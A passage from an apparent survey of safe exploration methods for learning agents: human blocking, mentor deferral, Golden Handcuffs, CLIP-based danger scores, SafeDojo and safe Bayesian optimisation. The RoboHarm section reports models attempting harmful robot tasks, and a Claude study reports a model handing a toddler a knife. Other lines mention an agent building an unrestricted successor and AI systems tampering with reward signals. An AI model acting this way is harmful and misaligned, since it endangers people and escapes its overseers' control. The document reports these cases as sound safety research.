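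Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments. They suggested calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. They also suggested using agents that attempt many catastrophic actions early, while someone is there to block those actions.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that existing robotics systems generally rely on a person to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. It proposes a second learning agent that decides when to intervene and what to do, with human takeover as a backup.

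### Feedback on imagined behaviour

A person can also judge behaviour that has not happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presented ReQueST, a method developed partly at DeepMind. ReQueST generates imagined behaviour using a forward model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A user labels each step of this behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and together they form the reward model.

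ReQueST searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the user:

- behaviour about which the networks disagree most, because a label there is likely to change their predictions;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may expose a mistake, such as a high score for a shortcut across the pool;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, so that the user can check what the networks treat as unsafe;
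- behaviour as different as possible from anything the user has labelled.

The program also gives more weight to behaviour that is likely under the forward model. The user may see nonsensical sequences if this weight is too low, and sees little unusual behaviour if it is too high.

The designers assign a fixed reward to each label, and the reward model averages these rewards, weighted by each label's predicted probability. Suppose good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10. If the networks give the step into the pool an 80 per cent chance of being good and a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts work. It plans each move by using the forward model to compare possible action sequences.

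*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a test in which an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map with a trap in the upper right corner. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right during testing. Agents trained with earlier methods quickly found the goal and had no reason to go near the trap during training. ReQueST generated imagined states in and around the trap. In testing, the resulting agent never entered it, while agents trained with the earlier methods failed 75 per cent of the time. These experiments used computer programs in place of human users.

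The weak point is the data for the forward model, which Reddy and colleagues collected by letting an agent act at random in the training environment. A delivery robot that did this could fall down the stairs before any labelling had begun. The researchers noted that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random data, but did not test this.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first explored the arena by keyboard for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere but avoid the edge. Labelling took only ten more hours. A contractor watched imagined clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was.

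ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls with ReQueST were mistakes by the contractors. The finished ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had given low scores to positions near the edge, so the agent could learn to keep away without any example of a fall.

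This works only if there is a warning zone between safety and danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no states between safe and broken. They suggest such a robot might practise with plastic cups. They also point out that in some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, only a few experts can explore safely, so it would be hard to share the work among twenty people.

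Porters would have to steer the delivery robot around the building for many hours. The forward model could represent the pool reliably only if they had driven the robot close to it.

### A mentor who does the exploring

The agents described so far either learn from people before acting alone or learn under constant supervision. An agent could instead decide when to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They then proposed Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted program.

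Mentee assigns a probability to each possible environment and to each policy the mentor might be following. At every step, it calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor takes over for a while, measured by how far these probabilities would move. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half to a porter always turning left at a junction, and one half to his always turning right. Watching him turn once would give it 1 bit of information, and watching him again would give none.

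The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor at time $t$ is

$$\beta_t=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designers choose. The weights add up to at most 1, so the result is a valid probability. The formula includes earlier estimates because some lessons take many steps, and Mentee needs a reasonable chance of following the mentor to the end of one.

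Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the long run, Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor falls to zero and Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The proof relies on Mentee's initial uncertainty being finite. If Mentee starts with 50 bits of uncertainty, it cannot expect to gain a whole bit of information more than 50 times. When it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own plan were worse.

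The theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that rewards in the distant future count for little. They do not establish how soon Mentee catches up with the mentor.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also did better than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps.

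However, Mentee is most likely to defer where it has most to learn, even if other situations are more dangerous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while following its own plan. If it has only a 5 per cent chance of deferring as it approaches the pool, it will probably act on its own judgement.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A more direct rule is to ask whenever a situation differs too much from those the mentor has already handled. The first theorem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* shows that this rule is not enough by itself. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

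The proof uses many small risks. Suppose an agent meets a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1, and has two actions to choose from. The range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. The risks it takes add up to about

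$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{40{,}000} = 11.25 ,$$

so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of simple policies. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of choices. Rules of the form "stop if an edge is closer than $\theta$ metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no value of $\theta$ makes the robot stop at 2 metres but continue at 1. For such classes, the theorem also requires that situations not be concentrated too heavily in a small region. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

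The agent also needs a version of the Lipschitz assumption, called local generalization. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. Then

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

In other words, the mentor's answer for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

In the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent weights each policy in the class by how well that policy has predicted the mentor's answers, and uses these weights to propose an action. It then looks at past situations where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the one most similar to the current situation. If the distance between the two is more than $\varepsilon$, the agent asks and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it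 takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random, even in familiar situations, to improve its predictions.

Suppose the delivery robot is 0.4 metres from the stairs and proposes to drive forward. If the nearest place where it asked and the porter drove forward was 1 metre from the stairs, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 metres, the robot asks.

This rule limits the damage from a wrong prediction. The agent acts without asking only if the mentor chose the same action in a state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so a mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. With $L = 0.1$ per metre and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ metres, ten mistakes add at most 2 percentage points. The random questions keep the number of mistakes small.

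For $T$ steps in $n$ dimensions, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the number of questions and the regret by comparison with the mentor grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} .$$

This includes environments where mistakes are permanent and nobody returns the agent to the start. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, the agent asks before its first move and follows the mentor. The agent never observes a reward, so its behaviour must be safe under every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses this to show that the agent reaches much the same states as the mentor would, and therefore gets nearly as much reward.

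Both quantities shrink as a share of $T$, but slowly. Cutting the rate of questions to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps in one dimension, a million times as many in two, and $10^{22}$ times as many in ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that recordings made in advance could reduce the number of questions considerably, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

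### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (April 2026), Ebtekar and Cohen use the agent's pessimism to decide when a mentor should take over. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes control whenever the agent's predicted value, a weighted average of future rewards, falls to −1 or below.

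Suppose $L = 999$, and the agent gives probability $p$ to a disaster that would bring a reward of −999 forever. Its predicted value is at most

$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-999) = 1-1000p ,$$

so a mentor takes over if $p$ reaches 0.2 per cent.

The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. If an event has never happened, some of these environments match all the agent's experience so far but give a reward of $-L$ forever once the event occurs. This reverses the argument behind the "Try Everything" lemma, in which an agent has to press a button because the next press might lead to heaven.

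The agent gives more probability to such environments when the event is simpler. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, for some constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ on its own initiative before a mentor has done so. For example, a robot then never chooses to drive onto a surface that reflects the ceiling lights unless a mentor has done so first. Each extra bit in $K(E)$ doubles the value of $L$ that the guarantee requires.

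A second theorem bounds the agent's regret relative to its best mentor when mentors also take over at random. They do so with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ and stay in control for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Regret then grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. This rate does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the constants in the bound can be very large. They depend on $L$, $\gamma$ and the probability, which must be above zero, that the agent initially gave to the true environment.

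Mentors would have to work for a long time under this schedule. With $\gamma = 0.99$, after a million steps, each random takeover lasts 230 steps and there are about 100 steps between takeovers, so mentors are in control about 70 per cent of the time. After a billion steps, they are still in control about 26 per cent of the time.

The agent is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They also acknowledge that it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, so it may never achieve a result beyond all its mentors. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

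### Mentors who are costly, mistaken or unaware

Liaw and Plaut object that having a human supervise every system becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and that an agent may have to stay safe before help arrives. They therefore studied an agent that can abstain instead of asking for help. The usual reply is that the agent asks less often over time, but at the rates above, a building's staff could still spend years answering questions.

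Another way to save human time is to ask only after something has gone wrong. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns to recognise states it cannot leave without assistance, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. It tries to avoid these states and calls for help if it enters one, so nobody has to watch it constantly. This works when a person can put the object back, but help comes too late if the robot has already been damaged by falling down a stairwell.

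Mentors also make mistakes, as the contractors who fell off the arena did. The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, they allow the agent about the same chance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* says that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better not to build the application if no such mentor exists.

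Blocking and ReQueST both fail if the mentor does not recognise that an action is dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues accept that people can probably recognise the dangers in tasks of current interest, but expect this to become less likely as AI systems find subtler ways to interfere with their own reward signals.

Methods in which the mentor acts instead of judging are less demanding for people. Cohen and colleagues argue that a mentor may never carry out some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, even if he would not recognise it as dangerous. For example, a porter who always walks around the pool demonstrates a safe route, even if he doesn't know that water could damage a robot. Similarly, Ebtekar and Cohen require their mentors to know a safe action but not to recognise every catastrophic one. This is still demanding, because a mentor who takes over must deal with whatever situation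 the agent has created, and no mentor may have faced that situation before.

### What the agent must know to ask in time

In the theorems, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. The person in the Pong experiment took 0.8 seconds per observation, so the researchers slowed the game down. They also chose catastrophes that a single action could prevent at the last moment. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.8 seconds. If it needs another 1.2 metres to stop, it has to ask at least 2.4 metres before the edge.

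The robot could stop before asking a person, but only if stopping is a safe fallback policy and the robot can predict its stopping distance. For tasks where waiting does no harm, Saunders and colleagues suggest blocking every action that might lead somewhere new until a person has had time to judge it. A helicopter in the air cannot wait like this, so it would have to detect an unfamiliar situation much earlier.

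The agent also has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues needs correct distances between situations, though it does not need the value of $L$. In their example, two spots on an X-ray measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. Even if the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, the spots would be almost identical by a measure of distance based on size alone, and the agent would not ask. They compare their requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem.

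The pool in the lobby creates the same difficulty. The robot's distance sensors give almost the same readings there as in thousands of places where porters have told it to drive forward, so it has no reason to ask. The Golden Handcuffs agent doesn't measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones, but it can only react to events in its record of actions, observations and rewards. If water and floor produce the same readings, nothing in that record prompts a mentor to take over until the robot is in the pool.

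## General knowledge from language and vision models

A person would keep a robot out of a pool in a building she has never visited, because she has read about water and seen pictures of it. Models trained on text and images from the internet have had access to the same kind of information. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) argue in *Seeing Before Colliding* that such models already hold general knowledge of what safe and unsafe situations look like. A designer could then describe a danger in words, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", instead of engineering a detector for it. If this works, a robot could recognise stairs, fire and knives on its first day, even if nobody had marked them on a floor plan and no earlier robot had run into them.

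### From a sentence to a constraint

Some methods start from a written rule, such as "keep out of the water". A neural network called an interpreter takes the rule and the robot's observations as input and identifies which situations break the rule. The learning algorithm counts those situations as costs and solves an ordinary CMDP, so adding a rule only requires writing a new sentence. But the interpreter must be trained first, and Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* that in a 2021 method by Yang, Hu and colleagues, it learned from the environment's own cost signal. Designers therefore had to write a cost function before they could use sentences instead.

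Other methods avoid this training by using a frozen model, whose weights stay unchanged after release. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a vector, and its training placed images close to their captions. The cosine similarity between an image's vector and a caption's vector therefore indicates how well the caption fits the image.

For a simulated racecar, Tetteh and Fleming wrote four captions about good driving, such as "the car is driving efficiently without collisions", and four about trouble, such as "the car is colliding with obstacles". CLIP compares each camera image with all eight. If $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the average similarities to the two groups, the safe score and the danger score are

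$$r_{\text{vlm}}=\frac{u^{+}+1}{2},\qquad c_{\text{vlm}}=\frac{u^{-}+1}{2}.$$

The danger score affects the fine $\lambda$ for each unit of cost, which a standard algorithm adjusts as in OpenAI's example of the self-driving car. To the usual term, based on the average cost $J_C$ of an episode and the limit $d$, Tetteh and Fleming added a second one:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta_1(J_C-d)+\eta_2(\bar c_{\text{vlm}}-\tau).$$

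Here $\bar c_{\text{vlm}}$ is the average danger score over a batch of experience, $\tau$ is a reference level, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are step sizes. They expected the danger score to rise as the car approached a barrier, which would increase the penalty before many collisions had happened.

The safe score earns the agent a bonus of $0.1\,\kappa\,r_{\text{vlm}}$ at each step. The weight $\kappa$ is meant to express how confident CLIP is. In its default form,

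$$\kappa=\big|\,2\sigma\big(100\,(u^{+}-u^{-})\big)-1\,\big|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If an image has a similarity of 0.27 to the safe captions and 0.25 to the others, $\kappa$ is 0.76 and the bonus is 0.048. If the two similarities are the other way round, $\kappa$ is still 0.76, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. An image that fits the danger captions better can therefore earn almost the same bonus as one that fits the safe captions better.

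### The claims of June 2026

Tetteh and Fleming tested the method on a simulated racetrack with barriers, where each episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 steps of contact. At the end of training, plain PPO averaged 269 steps of contact, and a version that only penalizes collisions averaged 55.8. The full method averaged 22.5, and four of its five training runs were within the limit. Its return was 31.8, compared with 0.7 for the version that only penalizes collisions. In one plotted run, the danger score rose several steps before a collision.

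They also used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and counted an episode as catastrophic if its cost was more than four times the limit. On the medium setting, the catastrophe rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent. They reported no such improvement on the easy and hard settings. In another experiment, on the racetrack, they added the danger score directly to the cost of each step. With one learning algorithm, this led to catastrophes in 20 per cent of episodes, compared with 13 per cent without CLIP.

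Researchers have concluded that a frozen model can detect danger before a collision, and that an agent can use this warning to avoid violating its constraint.

### Rehearsal in generated video

*SafeDojo* (2026) lets a robot arm practise in video generated by a neural network. This video can show dangers that are not yet in a camera's view. The arm's policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The video comes from Wan 2.2, a general-purpose video generator that *SafeDojo* trains further to predict what the camera would show after each group of eight movements.

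For each instruction, the policy proposes 16 attempts, and the video model predicts the frames each would produce. One network uses these frames to estimate whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability that each movement will touch an obstacle, and an attempt's risk score is the average of its 16 highest probabilities. If 16 of 200 movements have a 0.3 chance of contact and the rest have none, the score is 0.3, which is above the limit of 0.2. An average over all 200 movements would be 0.024, which is below the limit despite the 16 risky movements.

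The program then compares the attempts with one another. For attempt $i$, it measures how far the reward and the cost lie above the group's average, in standard deviations, and combines them:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{reward}}-\eta\,A_i^{\text{cost}}.$$

The policy becomes more likely to repeat attempts with a high $A_i$. Suppose a direct reach past a vase scores 1.5 for reward and 2 for cost, while a detour scores 1 and −0.5. With $\eta=0.2$, $A_i$ is 1.1 for both. With $\eta=0.6$, it is 0.3 for the direct reach and 1.3 for the detour. The program raises $\eta$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

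The main tests used 16 simulated tasks in four groups. When obstacles were near the target, as in training, SafeDojo completed 53.25 per cent of attempts without a collision, compared with 39 per cent for the policy it started from and 45 per cent for SafeVLA, the best earlier method. When obstacles were along the arm's path, which did not happen in training, SafeDojo completed 49.62 per cent and SafeVLA 49.50 per cent.

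SafeDojo's lead in the first test came from completing more tasks. Including attempts with collisions, SafeDojo completed 64.5 per cent and SafeVLA 54.25 per cent. About 17 per cent of each method's completed attempts included a collision.

The general video model supplied knowledge of how scenes change when an arm moves, but SafeDojo learned which movements end in contact from 1,500 labelled recordings per group of tasks, half of them with collisions. Like the critics that learn from recorded failures, it needs new recordings when the dangers change. However, all the recorded collisions were simulated. For five tasks on real robot arms, the researchers added only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, and the arms completed 70 per cent of attempts without a collision. The number of attempts was small, and *SafeDojo* advises caution about this figure.

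Errors in the generated video can build up over a long attempt, and a yes-or-no label for contact does not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. The finished policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, but *SafeDojo* notes that this does not show that a deployed robot would satisfy its constraint.

### A second test of the danger score

In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) re-examined their own method in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* and found no evidence that CLIP anticipates collisions. Using 360 episodes on the racetrack, they compared the danger scores in the last 1 to 40 steps before a contact with the scores at other times. They measured the difference with the AUC, the probability that a random moment before a contact has a higher score than a random other moment. An uninformative score gives 0.5. All 96 values were between 0.149 and 0.497,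 so the danger score tended to be lower before a contact, whereas a useful warning would be higher. Using the number of steps since the start of the episode as the score gave values from 0.512 to 0.614.

The danger score had almost no effect on the fine either. On the racetrack its average was 0.624. With the settings $\eta_2=0.01$ and $\tau=0.5$, the extra term was

$$0.01\times(0.624-0.5)=0.00124 .$$

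The software added an extra term to the gap between cost and limit. The median size of that gap across 189 training runs was 15.2. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the training records without the extra term, the penalty changed by at most 0.00036.

This design averages over batches of 20,000 steps, which discards the order of the steps, so a better image model would not have fixed the problem. A perfect alarm that sounded ten steps before every crash would have the same average as one that sounded ten steps after.

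Tetteh and Fleming proved in October that adding the score to the cost of each step can fail for a related reason. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, the score adds an average of 1 unit per episode plus 0.2 units for every unit of true cost. A limit of 25 on the total then allows a true cost of $(25-1)/1.2=20$. The designers could get the same constraint by setting the limit to 20 and leaving out the camera. The proof requires this relation to hold for every policy, and Tetteh and Fleming did not show that CLIP's scores satisfy it.

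The high returns reported in June came mostly from the bonus. A safe score of 0.62 at full confidence adds about 62 points over 1,000 steps. Without the bonus, the full method's return was 0.06 instead of 31.8. In 1,000 test episodes by 20 trained agents, no car completed any of the track's seven stages. The cars with lower costs had mostly driven shorter distances.

The MetaDrive results changed as well. The June tests were supposed to use new traffic scenarios, but the simulator mapped their numbers back into the training set, so that scenario 10,007 was the same as scenario 7. It could also change the traffic at every restart. In September, Tetteh and Fleming kept the traffic fixed, treated the results as tests on familiar scenarios, and trained more agents on the hard setting. They obtained these catastrophe rates:

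| MetaDrive setting | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The improvement on the medium setting disappeared, and one appeared on the hard setting, where June's tests had found none. Some of the safer cars may have barely driven, since 28.6 per cent of the hard episodes with CLIP had no cost but a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent without CLIP. Repeating the training with the same configuration also changed the catastrophe rate by 8.2 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

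### What CLIP was responding to

In the October paper, Tetteh and Fleming investigated why the scores fall before a contact. They used cars whose policies had never received a CLIP score, so the driving could not have adapted to it. Three policies produced 180 episodes with 130 separate contacts. For each contact, they compared the confidence $\kappa$ in the steps before it with the value at a contact-free moment in the same episode.

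The confidence began to fall about 20 steps before contact. It was 0.16 lower than at the comparison moments, and still 0.13 to 0.15 lower when the nearest obstacle was at a similar distance and direction in both. CLIP's output therefore contains some information about a coming contact. Tetteh and Fleming considered that CLIP might recognise the approaching obstacle, or that the image might look less like a racecar on a track, the scene most of the captions describe. A car that has turned off its line can lose sight of the track before any barrier comes into view.

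If CLIP recognised obstacles, the fall should be largest when one is near. It was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was far away but only 0.34 when it was close, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. This suggests that CLIP did not recognise obstacles, but Tetteh and Fleming did not test the difference directly.

Changing the captions gave clearer results. When Tetteh and Fleming negated the four safe captions, the score fell by 0.51 standard deviations before a contact, almost the same as the 0.53 with the original captions. With captions about unrelated scenes, it rose by 0.44. They also built a score from what all eight captions have in common, with no distinction between safe and dangerous, and it kept 73 per cent of the effect. CLIP could hardly have separated the two groups, because the average similarity between a safe caption and a danger caption was 0.883,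 the same as between two safe ones.

The camera's viewpoint also mattered. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same moments of each drive from four views. On the racetrack, only the driver's view showed a clear fall before contact. In another simulated task, three of the four views showed it, and in a third, only the two views from above did. They found no signal in MetaDrive's usual view from above at any of the 51 time offsets they checked, although CLIP had seemed to reduce catastrophes in that simulator.

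To find out what had reduced them, they trained new agents on the hard MetaDrive setting. Some agents received a bonus weighted by the real confidence, while others received one weighted by a fixed confidence of 0.85 or by confidence values recorded in a different episode.

| Confidence used for the bonus | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 28.1% |
| CLIP's confidence for the current image | 19.2% |
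| Constant 0.85 | 17.6% |
| CLIP's confidence from another episode | 21.0% |

A constant did about as well as CLIP's judgement of the current image, but the experiment was too small to prove that the two are equal or to measure the constant's benefit precisely. The September paper defines the bonus as the confidence multiplied by the safe score. If only the confidence was fixed, the safe score could still vary with the image, and the result would be stronger evidence against the confidence weight than against CLIP as a whole.

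Together, the two later papers undermine most of the June argument. The danger score gave no warning on the racetrack and had little effect on the learning rule, and the improvement on the hard MetaDrive setting does not require a confidence weight that varies with the image. The papers do not show that every image model fails to detect hazards. With the same eight captions, the danger score of a larger version of CLIP rose by 0.84 standard deviations before a contact. The smaller version's score also rose, by 0.39, when Tetteh and Fleming replaced the captions with two labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". They did not repeat the distance and caption-meaning tests on the larger version, so its score may also reflect the general scene. Their largest model, Qwen2-VL-7B, is still small compared with the models that now control robots directly.

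### Models that recognise hazards and act anyway

In September 2026, the company Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of whether such models refuse dangerous instructions. Two of the three models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are general-purpose. They received camera images and issued commands to move a pair of real robot arms. The third, MolmoAct2 from the research institute Ai2, turns images and instructions directly into movements and cannot refuse in words.

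Digital Trends reports that each model received each of five instructions 20 times, with identical wording. The instructions were to stab a baby doll, heat a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, put a power bank in water, and mix bleach with ammonia. According to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, every scene also contained a harmless object, such as bread or vegetables, the robot could have used instead. Human raters sorted the 300 trials into five categories, from refusal on safety grounds to completed harmful act.

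Fable refused to stab the doll in all 20 trials, but it attempted all 80 trials of the other four tasks. Astra refused twice on safety grounds in 100 trials, neither time in the doll task. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Fable completed 34 of the 80 trials it attempted, Astra 60 of 97 and MolmoAct2 6 of 71. Many of the attempts failed because the robots were clumsy, and more skilful robots would lose this accidental protection. For example, Fable got the screwdriver into the toaster in 6 of 20 trials and Astra in 7.

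The doll was the only target that looked human, and its instruction was the only one that named a violent act. As Tom's Hardware notes, the test cannot show which of the two made Fable refuse. Fable's behaviour is consistent with a model that reacts to an obviously violent request but overlooks a danger that depends on physics or chemistry. RoboHarm did not separately ask the models whether heating the can was dangerous, so they may have missed the hazard or noticed it and carried on.

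In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model steering a simulated robot. The models' written answers were nearly always safe. When steering the robot, the models often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in a home. They do show that a model can give safe answers about a written situation and still act dangerously when it has to interpret that situation through a robot.

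RoboHarm tests obedience to instructions, but an exploring agent chooses its own actions, often ones nobody has thought of. A robot might put a can on a burner only when told to. It might also refuse to stab a doll but still knock a can onto a burner while learning to clear a table. To measure how useful these models are for safe exploration, researchers would need to have them judge the actions a learning agent proposes, then count the dangerous ones they approve.

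### New knowledge, with no stated error

General-purpose models are a new source of prior knowledge because, unlike the other sources, they draw on data that nobody had to collect for the particular robot. The delivery robot had encountered no pool in its ten buildings, and its designers had not thought of one, but pictures and descriptions of pools are common in the internet data used to train these models.

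Designers still had to add knowledge of the particular task to use this general knowledge. Tetteh and Fleming wrote captions for a racecar, and changing the caption or camera could reverse or remove the signal. *SafeDojo* needed thousands of simulated recordings with labelled collisions. For the delivery robot, somebody would have to write a caption about water and decide where to mount the camera. The camera's height could matter because few photographs show a pool from knee height.

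The resulting danger score has the same role as a designer's list of dangers, but it is harder to check, because a score of 0.62 has no unit that could be measured in the building. Someone can understand the captions and still be wrong about what the score measures, since CLIP gave nearly the same signal when the safe captions were negated.

This is also why the method has no safety guarantee. A proof would need to start from a number, such as SOOPER's limit on its simulator's error. Tetteh and Fleming mention control methods that can allow for errors in perception. These methods need an estimate of the machine's state and a bound on that estimate's error, and CLIP's score provides neither.

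Suppose tests showed that a model recognises 98 pools out of 100. That rate would apply only to pools and cameras like those in the test. Taking more images would not help much, because a model that mistakes a particular pool for polished stone will probably make the same mistake in the next image. The robot would have a 2 per cent chance of being in a building whose pool the model misses, which already exceeds a 1 per cent limit on the risk of a fatal accident.

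The missing guarantee matters less if the model can only make the robot more cautious. The robot could stop and ask a porter whenever the model reports water, even if the floor plan shows none. As long as stopping is safe, a false alarm only delays the robot by a few minutes, and a pool the model misses leaves the robot no worse off than it was without the model. If the designers instead use the model to permit routes that their other checks would reject, a single missed pool could destroy the robot.

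## How practitioners can check what they know

An image model needs no guarantee if a robot uses it only to detect water and stop. But when a robot drives onto a new stretch of floor because of a proof that this is safe, it depends on every assumption in the proof. Its owners can check some of these, such as a stopping distance, with a tape measure. Others are numbers that few engineers could estimate, and a guarantee based on such a number is of little use because nobody can tell whether it applies.

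*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) argues that users of a safe learning method must be able to judge whether its assumptions are realistic, even though nobody can usually prove them. Researchers disagree about which assumptions meet this standard in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine by trying one combination of settings at a time and using a statistical model to choose the next. The best-known example is SafeOpt, which expands outwards from a known safe setting.

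### A number nobody can look up

SafeOpt's safety proof needs an upper limit $B$ on the RKHS norm of the safety function $g$, which measures how complex $g$ is relative to the Gaussian process model. The limit determines how wide the confidence intervals must be:

$$|g(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le (B+e_t)\,\sigma_t(x).$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the model's prediction, $\sigma_t$ its standard deviation, and $e_t$ an allowance for measurement noise. If $B$ is 10, the interval extends at least 10 standard deviations each way. Most implementations use 2, 3 or 4 instead.

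In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that gave an engineer a usable limit. One description treats the norm as a kind of energy that is high when the function fluctuates rapidly. This helps intuition, but an engineer can't use it to turn "the slope of the floor changes gradually" into a number such as 10. Others calculate the norm from the function's values, but a finite number of values gives only a lower limit, not the upper limit that safety requires.

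If $B$ is very large, the intervals become so wide that the algorithm cannot certify anything new, and practitioners do not know which values count as large. They also cannot find $B$ by trial and error, because the algorithm has to be safe from its first test.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the usual shortcut, intervals of two standard deviations, on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from a quarter of its input range, then checked the intervals over the whole range. On average, the function left its interval somewhere in 27 per cent of the sets.

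### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Their alternative is an algorithm called LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It certifies a new setting $x'$ from a measurement $y$ at a setting $x$ if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

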